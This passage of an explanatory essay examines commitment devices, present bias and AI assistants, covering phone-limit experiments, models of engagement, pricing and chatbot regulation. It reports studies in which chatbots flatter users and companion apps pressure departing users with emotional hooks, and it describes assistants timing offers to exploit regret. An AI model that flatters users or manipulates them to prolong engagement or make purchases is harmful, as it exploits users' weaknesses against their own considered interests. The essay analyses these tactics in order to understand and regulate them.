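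Laibson's explanation is that commitment often costs more than it saves, even for someone who understands their own bias perfectly. In the model, a person has a single chore to do. The effort costs $20 on average, but it ranges from $0 to $40 depending on what else they have to do that day, and they learn the day's figure only when it arrives. Each day of delay costs another $5. The person has a β of 0.7 and can bind themselves beforehand to do the chore on the first day. The deadline has no exception for busy days, because nobody else can check how busy the person is.

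With these figures, the average costs come out as follows.

| Arrangement | Effort | Delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding deadline on the first day | $20.00 | $0 | $20.00 |
| Free to choose, β = 0.7 | $7.34 | $8.63 | $15.97 |
| Free to choose, no present bias | $10.00 | $5.00 | $15.00 |

With no deadline, the person waits for a day when the chore costs less than about $14.70, whereas without present bias they would do it on any day when it costs less than $20. This procrastination costs them only about $1, and the deadline that would prevent it would leave them $4 worse off than having no deadline.

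In this example, the deadline could be worth having only if delay were more expensive, between about $11 and $37 a day. Above $37, the person would do the chore at once anyway. Even within that range the deadline saves at most $2, so the person wouldn't arrange it for $5, Laibson's rough estimate of the money and hassle involved. People who underestimate their bias see even less reason to pay.

Laibson expects free or nearly free devices to attract more users. An AI assistant is nearly free, since Alice only has to type a sentence. The larger drawback remains, because the assistant may hold her to a plan on a day when it no longer suits her. She can say that tonight is different, but the assistant cannot easily check. Alice also has to do the chore only once, while the temptation to break her diet returns every night and can do more damage. Laibson leaves open how often commitment is worth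 more in other settings.

People may also sign up without wanting to be bound. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) discusses a study of gym users in which Carrera and colleagues showed that some people accept an unfamiliar commitment contract to please the researchers or because they choose carelessly, not because they foresee a problem with self-control. Similarly, a user who taps "yes" when an assistant offers to hold them to their plans may not want to be held to them.

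### Self-set limits on phone use

The experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song is the most relevant to AI assistants, because they tested software that blocks people at their own earlier request. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads. Everyone installed Phone Dashboard, an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

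A random group could also use Phone Dashboard to set a daily time limit for each of these apps. When the time ran out, Phone Dashboard blocked the app, and in most cases the user could not lift the block until the next day. A separate random draw decided who would receive $2.50 for every hour they cut from their usual use over three weeks. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report the results of both in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief published in June.

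| | Self-set limits | Payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in daily use while in force | 22 minutes (16%), over 12 weeks | 56 minutes (39%), over 3 weeks |
| Fall in daily use afterwards | Limits stayed available | 19 minutes in the next 3 weeks, then 12 minutes |
| Gain in self-reported well-being | 0.04 standard deviations (not significant) | 0.09 standard deviations |

Payments cut use by more than twice as much as limits did, but somebody has to fund them. Limits cost almost nothing, and their effect declined only slightly over the 12 weeks. They were also far more popular than the locked accounts or the smoking contract. Of the people who could set limits, 89 per cent did so, and 78 per cent set limits tight enough to restrict their use and kept using them into the final weeks. On average, participants would give up $4.20 for another three weeks of access to the limit feature. This fits Laibson's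 prediction that people will use cheap commitment devices. However, the surveys had guided people through setting limits that matched their own ideal use, and Allcott and colleagues expect that the feature would have had less effect on its own.

They also give reasons why Carrera's criticism applies less to them. Their participants set and kept limits over many weeks, rather than signing a single strange contract. Those who used the limits more were also more likely to say they wanted to cut down. When people had to choose between the payment scheme and a fixed sum, 24 per cent said they valued the scheme more because it would give them an incentive to use their phones less.

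#### Where the figure of 31 per cent comes from

The brief attributes 31 per cent of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day, to self-control problems. This estimate comes from a model that combines the two halves of the experiment, and no fall of that size was observed when people set limits.

In their model, Allcott and colleagues first assume that the limits removed all of people's self-control problems, which makes the direct effect of those problems 22 minutes a day. They call this conservative, because if the limits solved only part of the problem, the full effect must be larger. They then account for habit. People the researchers had paid to cut down were still using their phones less six weeks after the payments stopped, so using less now must reduce the desire to use them later. In the model, the habit of someone who kept within their limits for good would continue to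 weaken, and their use would eventually settle 48 minutes a day lower.

So more than half of the 48 minutes is a projection that assumes habits fade by a constant proportion each period and demand is linear. The model also leaves out the effect of one person's use on their friends. Including this effect would probably make the total larger. The estimate also rose under most of the alternative assumptions Allcott and colleagues tried, and when they adjusted the sample to better match the American population.

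The definition behind the figure is more open to dispute than the arithmetic. It counts any use beyond what people would have chosen in advance as a self-control problem. Someone who thinks the later self may know better than the planning self would not accept that all 48 minutes are a mistake.

The evidence on well-being is weaker than the evidence on time spent on the phone. People in both groups reported fewer signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or picking up the phone without thinking, and those who received payments also found it easier to concentrate. Neither group became clearly happier, less anxious or more satisfied with life, though the study measured these outcomes after at most six weeks of reduced use. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, before short videos spread across platforms, so the figures may not describe phone use in 2026.

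### A commitment that users can switch off

Phone Dashboard was a fairly hard device. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) tested a very soft one, which the user could drop with a tap. They surveyed 606 American YouTube users and recruited 46 who wanted to change how they used the site. The recruits watched YouTube through a special app for three weeks, with a different version each week. The Explore version opened with recommendations and played one video after another. The Focus version opened with a search bar and hid recommendations unless the user turned them on. The Switch version let people move between the two at any time.

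The app regularly asked participants to rate their experience from 1 to 7. The table gives the medians.

| | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in control | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Fit with personal goals | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Minutes in the app that week | 117 | 145 | 107 |

Focus still worked even though people could leave it at any moment. People switched a median of 8.5 times during the week, often for reasons that had little to do with temptation. Many searched for something specific in Focus, watched it, and then turned on Explore to find related videos. Lukoff and colleagues think Focus worked because people did not see the tempting recommendations when they first opened the app, so they had less to resist.

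The comparison favored the Switch version, though. Everyone used it last, after a week's practice with each of the others, and its only clear advantage over Focus was in satisfaction. Explore was also less tempting than the real YouTube, because its recommendations were not personalized and it added the word "viral" to every search, which annoyed people who were looking for something else. The researchers did not measure whether participants watched more on YouTube itself, or how many of their switches they regretted. The trial therefore shows that people who want to change like a soft commitment and will use it, but it does not show that the commitment holds when they are strongly tempted.

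The study also gives reason to doubt that minutes of use are a good measure of whether a commitment device helps. People spent the most time in Focus, yet rated it well above Explore because they felt the time was better spent. Only 37 per cent of the goals in the original survey were to spend less time on YouTube, and about half were to watch different things.

Lukoff and colleagues report that stricter tools generally cut screen time more but can frustrate users into abandoning them. Users of one such tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult restrictions and switch to easier ones over time. An assistant that refused to order Alice a burger might work better on any given night, but she might stop using it within a month. A softer one could suggest meals that fit her diet first and leave the burgers one tap away.

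### Chatbots that help people set goals

An assistant can also help earlier, when Alice is making the plan. Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 543 people in Britain to set themselves a goal with one of five chatbots. The simplest sent two fixed messages explaining what makes a good goal and a good plan. The most elaborate used OpenAI's GPT-4o to lead people through the process, suggest examples and point out what was missing, such as a date.

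The elaborate chatbot produced much better plans. On a scale from 0 to 4, independent raters gave its users' goals 3.62 for being specific, compared with 2.15 for the simplest bot, and gave their plans for acting on those goals 3.24, compared with 0.85. But its users seemed less determined to follow the plans. Their commitment, meaning how strongly they felt bound to the goal, averaged 3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.22, a difference that may be due to chance. Their stated intention to act was also lower, at 5.22 compared with 5.87. That difference is harder to dismiss as chance, though intention was not one of the study's main measures.

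Schimpf and colleagues offer several explanations. Spelling out a plan may make people notice how much effort it will take, or a plan a chatbot helped to write may feel less like their own. They add that lower commitment is not necessarily bad, because some people may have realised the goal did not suit them. Nobody can tell from this study which group achieved more, because participants answered the questions straight after a 10-to-15-minute chat and the researchers did not follow them up.

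This result is awkward for Alice's assistant because a detailed plan would help it judge later whether pizza counts as unhealthy and what she would accept as a good excuse. But if asking her for those details makes her care less about the diet, the assistant will get more override requests, though some will come from a better understanding of what she agreed to.

### Talking to a future self

Commitment devices restrict the later self. Another approach is to make people care more about their future selves, so that they need less restraint. Psychologists call how connected people feel to their future selves "future self-continuity", an idea close to Parfit's connectedness. Some have tried to strengthen it with pictures. *Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that bank customers who saw an aged image of themselves were 16 per cent more likely to pay into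 a retirement account.

Albrecht and colleagues went further and let people talk to a simulated future self. They asked 92 Americans aged 18 to 40 about their lives and hopes. Anthropic's Claude 4 then played each person as they might be in thirty years. One group wrote to this future self, another heard it in a copy of their own voice, and a third spoke to a moving portrait. A control group talked to a neutral voice. After seven to ten minutes, future self-continuity had risen by 0.60 to 0.80 points on the questionnaire in the first three groups and had not clearly changed in the control group. The three formats did not differ significantly in their effect. The researchers took all their measurements in one session, with only 23 people in each group.

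A larger study from an overlapping team casts doubt on how much the AI contributed. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) studied 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 facing a real decision, such as whether to go to graduate school or take a job. Some met a simulated future self who had taken one of the options, others met one for each option, and a control group thought the decision over without one. Future self-continuity rose by similar amounts in every group. The neutral voice in the first study may have been a weak comparison, because talking to it did not prompt people to imagine their own future in the same way.

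The future selves did influence what people chose.

| Future selves the person met | Change in choice | With future selves | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One who took the first option | Moved to the first option | 18.4% | 8.1% |
| One who took the second option | Moved to the second option | 15.4% | 5.3% |
| One for each option | Moved to either option | 34.2% | 10.8% |
| One for each option, and one for a third that the AI proposed | Chose the third option | 20.0% | 2.7% |

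The first two differences could be due to chance, but the other two are unlikely to be. This shows that the conversations persuade people, but not that they help people choose well. Every future self was designed to describe a path that had turned out happily. Poonsiriwong and colleagues stress that the future selves are simulations, not predictions, and they did not check later how anyone's decision worked out.

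An assistant could use the same method on Alice without refusing her anything. At midnight it could let her talk to a healthy sixty-year-old Alice who is glad she kept to the diet. But it could just as easily create one who fondly remembers the late burgers with her friends and wishes there had been more of them. The real sixty-year-old cannot correct either version, so whoever writes the future self has a lot of control over what Alice hears. Neither study tested everyday temptations like this one or looked at whether the effect lasts until the next day.

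### Who benefits

Commitment devices appear to help most when people already want to change and expect it to be hard. In the phone experiment, both limits and payments had more positive effects on people who had said they wanted to cut down and who showed more signs of addiction at the start. Among the smokers, 29 per cent of those who signed the contract wanted to quit immediately, compared with 16 per cent of those who declined.

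Most of the smokers who signed commitment contracts still lost their money, so wanting to change is not enough. People who recognize their present bias but underestimate it may choose a device too weak to work. People whose days are unpredictable, like the person with the chore in Laibson's model, may lose more from a firm commitment than from procrastinating.

The need for help also varies widely. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems add more than 100 minutes a day to the social media use of 13 per cent of their participants, but less than 10 minutes for another 22 per cent. About 42 per cent did not want to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that imposed the same limits on everyone would restrict many people who would gain little, which is a practical argument for setting limits only when a user asks.

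None of these experiments tested an AI assistant that refuses its user's later request. Phone Dashboard did something similar, but it enforced a limit in minutes, so it never had to interpret a plan or judge an excuse. Alice's assistant would have to decide what counts as unhealthy and whether to believe what she says about her doctor. She might resent a refusal more from an assistant she can talk to, or she might accept it more easily because the assistant can remind her of her reasons. A proper test would randomly assign users who had asked for refusals to an assistant that refuses, one that only reminds them, or one that obeys. Researchers would need to follow the users for months, count what they ordered through other apps, and ask which meals and which refusals they regretted.

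## How providers can profit from impulses and from commitments

The Phone Dashboard researchers earned nothing whether people kept or broke their limits. A company that runs an assistant usually has a financial stake in what its users do. If it takes a commission on every meal Alice orders, it earns more when she gives up her diet. If it sells her a yearly diet plan, it earns money when she signs up and may save money if she stops using the plan. Companies can therefore profit from people's impulses or from their good intentions, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

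### Why longer sessions can mean unhappier users

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model someone who looks through posts or videos one at a time. They divide this user into an impulsive side and a reflective side, and measure the user's benefit only by what the reflective side gets from the visit. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it still wants more.
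- W is the value of what the user could otherwise do in the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective side still wants another.
- p is the probability that an item is so tempting that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to.

A session has two parts. In the first, the reflective side wants to be there. It has had enough after any given item with probability 1 − q, so this part lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. After that, the user leaves as soon as an item fails to tempt them. The chance of at least one extra item is p, the chance of at least two is p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p) extra items. These bring the reflective side nothing, and each costs W. Adding the two parts gives

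net utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The reflective side then wants two items on average and gains 2 units from each. The table shows what happens as the provider makes its items more tempting.

| p | Session length | Net utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 11, if the user came | −5, so the user stays away |

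Sessions become three times as long between the first row and the third, and the user's benefit falls to zero. When p exceeds 0.8, the reflective side expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a provider can change only p, sessions are always longest at the point where the user gains nothing.

This can happen even if the provider means well. In the model, the provider wants its users to be happy but can see only their behaviour. Sessions of six items might mean either that p has risen to 0.8 or that p is still 0 and more interesting items have raised q to 5/6. In the second case the user gets 12 units instead of none, but session lengths alone do not show which case it is. An independent browser plug-in that reordered posts for the user's benefit would face the same problem if it learned only from the user's clicks.

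Tempting items may also be good ones, so removing every temptation does not solve the problem either. Suppose v = 3 + 2p, so that v rises with p. The user's net utility then peaks at 5, when p is 0.5. A provider that maximises session length will raise p to about 0.88, where net utility is again 0.

The user in this model is sophisticated and knows when a visit is no longer worthwhile. A naive user is less protected. Someone who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.9 expects to gain 3 units from a visit but loses 5, and will keep coming until they notice. Both the model and the estimate that self-control problems account for 31 per cent of social media use also assume that the reflective side's view is the right one.

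An assistant can raise p by ending each answer with a tempting offer to do one more thing. If Alice opens the assistant at eleven to set an alarm and is still chatting at midnight, W is the sleep she has lost.

### How far ahead users must look

Users could try to teach such a system what they want by ignoring what they do not want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also love a singer whose songs are distracting. The person's reflective side controls only whether to start listening. Once a song by the singer starts, the person listens for longer than they would to calm music, so a system that maximises listening time would tend to play the singer.

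If enough other users really do want the singer, this person can stand out only by refusing the singer's songs. Each refusal has a cost, because those songs are still better than silence. Let r_a be the value of a song by the singer and r_b the higher value of a calm one. Refusing means giving up r_a now to get r_b instead of r_a from the next song onwards. If the person discounts each further step by a factor γ (gamma), this is worthwhile when γ × r_b is greater than r_a. Shirali restates the condition as a critical horizon, using 1/(1 − γ) as a measure of how many steps ahead the person takes into account:

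1/(1 − γ) > r_b / (r_b − r_a)

If a calm song is worth 10 and one by the singer is worth 8, a person will turn down the singer's songs only if they look more than 5 songs ahead. If the singer's songs are worth 9, they must look more than 10 songs ahead. People who look less far ahead accept the singer's songs every time, and the system keeps serving its own objective.

In Shirali's model, users discount the future at a constant rate. Present bias makes steering harder, because the downside of refusing is immediate and the benefit comes later. With a present-bias parameter β of 0.75, about the average for non-monetary rewards, the critical horizon in the first example rises from 5 songs to about 6.3.

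A small button for showing disinterest can shorten the horizon, even though pressing it costs the user some effort. Let c be that cost, and let s be the time the user would spend on a calm song divided by the time they would spend on one by the singer. The critical horizon becomes

(r_b − (s × r_a − c)) / (r_b − r_a)

If the user listens to the singer for twice as long, s is 0.5. With a cost of 1, the horizon falls from 5 songs to 3.5. The button helps because the user no longer has to refuse all the singer's songs to show their preference, and can accept some of them and press the button as well.

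These results assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the system has already learned how different kinds of users behave. Real users and systems have to find this out. But the model explains why a user's occasional restraint may not change what a system offers.

Alice can send a clearer signal than a listener can, because she can tell her assistant what she wants. But if its developers trained it only to maximise engagement, it will use her words mainly to predict what will keep her talking. Shirali gives the example of a therapy chatbot that can prolong conversations by validating everything its client feels, even if this delays the client's progress. A client who starts each session willingly may never signal that anything is wrong.

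### Training on immediate approval

Developers can create this problem without measuring session length. They commonly train chatbots by asking people which of two answers they prefer, then adjusting the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This treats people's approval as a good guide to what they want, but they usually give it as soon as they have read the answer, before they have lived with its consequences.

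Suppose Alice asks at midnight whether one burger really matters. She might prefer being told she has earned it to being reminded of her plan. By morning she might prefer the reminder, but the developer will already have the rating she gave at midnight.

Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people, and the models trained to predict their preferences, sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic answer to a correct one. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it excessively flattering. The company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that had limited flattery.

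Myra Cheng and colleagues tested what this flattery does to people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). The 11 AI models they tested endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants in total, including one in which people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Sycophantic answers left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet people rated those answers as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who looked only at ratings and return visits would have concluded that the sycophantic chatbot was better.

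The evidence on dependence is less clear. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day reported more loneliness and emotional dependence, and spent less time with other people. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants decided how much to use the chatbot beyond a daily minimum. Heavy use may therefore have made people lonelier, or lonelier people may have used the chatbot more.

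### Companion apps that respond to a goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot is announcing a plan to end the conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how companion apps respond to these goodbyes. The apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or partner, and most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising.

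The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three collections of conversations, users said goodbye in about 12 to 23 per cent of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. The researchers then audited six popular apps. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the app's chatbot and say goodbye, and collected 200 replies from each app.

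| App | Replies with emotional pressure |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the five apps that used pressure was 37.4 per cent. Flourish, which used none, is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. The most common form of pressure was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies claimed that the chatbot needed the user, or described it grabbing the user's arm. The audit does not show whether the companies planned such replies or the models picked them up in training.

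To find out whether the pressure works, De Freitas and colleagues asked 1,161 American adults to chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Each person got one of six replies and could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The wording of the neutral reply differed slightly between the two experiments.

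| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint of one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot needs the user | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

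All five kinds of pressure kept people longer, but there was no sign that they stayed because they enjoyed it. The hint worked by making people curious, while the other replies often prompted a short, annoyed response. In about three quarters of a sample of 250 conversations that continued, people repeated their wish to leave. Many kept replying simply to be polite. A third experiment, with 1,160 people, found that the hint worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one, so its effect did not depend on a long relationship.

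The hint is the most worrying reply because it kept people longest without making them any more likely to want to quit the app. A company that judged replies by engagement and cancellations would drop the plea and the grabbed arm but keep the hint. However, the extra time averaged less than a minute and a half, and the experiments did not follow people over weeks or measure whether they regretted staying.

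An assistant could use the same hint on Alice without pretending to be her friend. If she says goodnight at eleven and it replies that it has just found something interesting about her favourite restaurant, she may still be talking to it when she gets hungry.

### Customers who overestimate themselves

A company can also profit from the self that makes plans. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), Stefano DellaVigna and Ulrike Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Members who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went an average of 4.3 times a month. They paid more than $17 per visit, although a ten-visit pass would have cost them $10 per visit. Over their membership, they paid an average of about $600 more than they would have with passes.

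Some sophisticated members may have knowingly paid more overall for a flat fee, because each visit then cost nothing extra and they had one less excuse for staying at home. But this does not explain why members who had stopped going took so long to cancel. On average, more than two full months passed between a monthly member's last visit and the end of the contract, at a cost of $187. DellaVigna and Malmendier think the most likely explanation is that members were overconfident about how often they would exercise and how promptly they would cancel.

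*Contract Design and Self-Control* (2004) works out what prices customers' overconfidence about their self-control should lead to. For exercise and other activities whose benefits come later, companies should charge a high fixed fee and little or nothing for each use. Naive customers accept the fee because they expect to use the service often. For tempting things, companies should charge a low price to join and a high price for each use, because naive customers expect to resist.

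AI providers have similar choices, and how they charge affects which of Alice's selves they profit from.

| How the provider earns money | When it earns most from Alice |
|---|---|
| Advertising, or a charge per message | She keeps chatting |
| Commission on orders | She gives in and buys the burger |
| Flat subscription | She pays but seldom uses it |
| Deposits that users forfeit to the provider | She makes a commitment and breaks it |

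A flat subscription gives the provider less reason to prolong a conversation, since it pays for the computing power behind every answer. But it also gives the provider a reason to exaggerate how much Alice will use the service. People who never use a subscription eventually cancel it, so a provider that fears cancellations may go back to encouraging engagement.

Deposits create the clearest conflict of interest. Two thirds of the Filipino smokers who signed a quitting contract lost their deposits, which went to charity. If the bank had kept the deposits, it would have earned more by recruiting smokers who were likely to fail.

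### When contracts with naive customers do little harm

Naive customers do not always lose much. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents* (2021), the economists Daniel Gottlieb and Xingtan Zhang studied contracts that spread a customer's spending over time. They found that the efficiency lost to present bias shrinks towards zero as the contract gets longer, even if the customer is naive. Efficiency here means how close the customer's spending plan comes to the best one with the same total cost, judged without present bias.

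The contracts attract customers with an option they expect to choose but never do. Suppose a contract lasts three months. In the second month, the customer can take a moderate sum at once, or almost nothing then and a very large sum in the third month. A naive customer signs because they expect to wait for the large sum, but when the second month comes, they take the moderate one.

Since the company never pays the large sum, it can promise a lot. But it has to be sure the customer will turn it down, so the bigger the bait, the more the company must offer as the alternative in the second month. Companies that compete for customers by improving their bait therefore end up giving the second month as much weight as the first. Only the last month still gets too little weight, because the customer has no later choice that could serve as bait.

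For example, a customer might have $300 to spend, a β of 0.5, no other discounting, and satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of spending.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive customer with no contract | $150 | $100 | $50 |
| Naive customer with the contract | $120 | $120 | $60 |
| Customer with no present bias | $100 | $100 | $100 |

Present bias costs the customer the equivalent of about 5 per cent of the budget under the three-month contract, and about 9 per cent without a contract. Over twelve months with a budget of $1,200, the contract provides about $104 in each of the first eleven months and $52 in the last, and the loss is about 1.5 per cent.

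This result means that a misleading contract is not proof of serious harm. But the result depends on conditions that an AI provider may not meet. Gottlieb and Zhang show that the loss does not vanish if companies don't know how present-biased their customers are, or if customers can also make contracts with other companies, as Alice can by opening another app. An assistant that handled all her money and shopping would come closer to an exclusive contract, but she would also find it much harder to leave.

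An efficient contract can also be a bad deal for the customer. Gottlieb and Zhang's result holds even when the company has all the bargaining power, so a contract may spread the customer's spending well over time while the company keeps most of the gains. Their model is also about smoothing spending, which is quite different from paying for a gym and not going.

### Streaks, subscriptions and well-timed offers

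Many apps count how many days in a row someone has used them. This streak is a soft commitment device, since the only penalty for breaking it is losing the streak. Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch found in *On or Off Track* (2023) that people who had done the same amount of an activity were more likely to continue when an app showed them an unbroken streak than a broken one, because keeping the streak had become a goal in itself.

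A streak can help someone who still wants to learn Spanish. Suppose instead that they have lost interest, so that today's lesson takes 3 units of effort and brings only 2 units of benefit. If losing a long streak would hurt by 2 units, they do the lesson and end up at −1, because skipping it would leave them at −2. Without a streak, they would have skipped the lesson and been at 0. The streak penalises a change of mind as heavily as a lapse. Providers can also charge users to restore lost streaks, as Snapchat does for some of its streaks, which count the days on which two friends have sent each other pictures.

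The streak supports Alice's diet if it counts evenings without a late order. If it instead counts days on which she has opened the assistant, it benefits the provider, and she could keep it going by ordering a burger every night.

Subscriptions that renew automatically turn one decision to join into many payments. Suppose that on the last day before renewal, cancelling takes 6 units of effort and saves a fee worth 10 units next month. With a β of 0.5, cancelling now feels like −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, so the subscriber lets it renew and plans to cancel before the next payment. If cancelling took only 4 units of effort, it would feel like +1 and the subscriber would cancel. A company can therefore keep this customer by requiring a phone call or adding two screens to the cancellation process. In the gym study, people on monthly contracts, who paid more for the right to cancel at any time, were 17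 per cent more likely to stay beyond a year than people who had signed up for a whole year.

An assistant can also choose when to ask for a commitment. The morning after eating a burger, Alice writes that she is disgusted with herself, and the assistant offers her a yearly diet plan for $120. Suppose the plan is worth $1 to her for each evening she follows it, and she will follow it on 50 evenings. On an ordinary day she would expect to follow it on 60 evenings and would refuse the offer, but that morning she expects to follow it on 200 and accepts.

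| When the assistant makes the offer | What Alice expects the plan to be worth | What it is really worth | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary afternoon | $60 | $50 | She refuses |
| The morning after a burger | $200 | $50 | She pays $120 |

A company can exploit Alice's shame without anyone there deciding to. If its software tries offers at different times and repeats whatever sells best, it will find the mornings when she is most suggestible, just as software that maximises session length finds the most tempting posts. An assistant also has better information than a gym, because Alice tells it how she feels. It could arrange a conversation with a simulated future self before making an offer, since such conversations have changed what people choose.

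The plan that Alice buys that morning has less authority than one she made on her own on a calm afternoon, because she bought it in an emotional state that the company had reason to wait for. It may still seem like her considered judgement, since it came first and was meant to guard against her late-night cravings. But if an assistant later refused to let her cancel because it respected her earlier self, it would in effect be protecting the company's sale.

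### What the law covers

OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies against pursuing engagement for its own sake, but these policies don't bind their competitors. Laws on chatbots and addictive design mostly address impulses, and the strictest protect children. The rules that protect people from their own commitments are mostly older consumer laws.

#### California

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft would have required companies to take reasonable steps to avoid rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to use a chatbot more. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee named sycophancy as its chief concern about such chatbots, but the legislature removed the rule on engagement. For adults, the law mainly requires companies to disclose that a chatbot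 is not human if users might be misled, and to have a procedure for conversations about suicide.

A second law, SB 1119 or Adam's Law, goes much further for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and most of its duties begin in July 2027. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a copy of the law on a bill-tracking site, lists default limits of one hour per session and two hours a day, which only a parent can change. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or flattering a child excessively. These rules cover most of the replies in the companion-app study. The law also addresses a form of commitment by requiring companies to try to prevent a chatbot from asking for purchases as a way to keep the relationship going.

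Adults may benefit indirectly. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that a company must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. They also expect the law to cover some general-purpose chatbots, since it applies to any that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. Alice's assistant might qualify, but the company does not have to apply these protections to her if it knows she is an adult.

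On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1709, which requires social media companies either to switch off features such as autoplay and endless scrolling for users under 16 or to bar those users entirely (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that the law defines addictive features so broadly that it amounts to a ban. Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to stop the law, which takes effect in January 2027 unless a court blocks it (Lecher 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*). Meta had already agreed to similar changes in an $18 billion settlement with US states (KALW 2026, *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids*).

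#### The European Union

The EU may soon have broader rules. On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main law on unfair commercial practices and add nearly twenty new duties, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the member states have yet to take a position. The proposal covers both kinds of exploitation. It would ban a list of manipulative designs, require an off switch for addictive features and act against subscription traps, according to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

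Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, writes that the proposal also covers AI agents acting on people's behalf, but argues that it leaves too much to users. An off switch is open to this criticism because it is a commitment device that users have to choose. It therefore helps sophisticated users more than naive ones, who see no need for it. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal would adequately protect people who use AI agents.

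Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, or are reasonably likely to. The ban could cover either kind of exploitation, but it probably does not cover a hint that keeps someone chatting for another minute. EU consumer law also gives people 14 days to withdraw from most contracts they make online, which would give Alice time to reconsider her yearly plan on a calmer day.

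#### Other rules

New York has required companion chatbots since November 2025 to remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they are not talking to a person. The reminder interrupts a long session but does not limit its length. Colorado passed a chatbot law in 2026 that also requires companies to estimate users' ages, as Eichen and Leong mention. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. They would forbid companion services to obstruct a user who wants to leave, which addresses the pressured goodbye more directly than a reminder does. For subscriptions, a 2010 US federal law requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

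| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Exploiting impulses | Exploiting commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Disclosure, but no limits on engagement | Not covered |
| California SB 1119 | Main duties from July 2027, for children | Time limits and rules on breaks and flattery | Purchases to keep the relationship |
| California AB 1709 | From January 2027, for under-16s, with lawsuits pending | Infinite scroll and autoplay | Not its main concern |
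| EU AI Act | Ban in force | Manipulation likely to cause significant harm | The same |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Manipulative and addictive design | Subscription traps |
| EU right of withdrawal | In force | Not covered | 14 days to withdraw from most online contracts |
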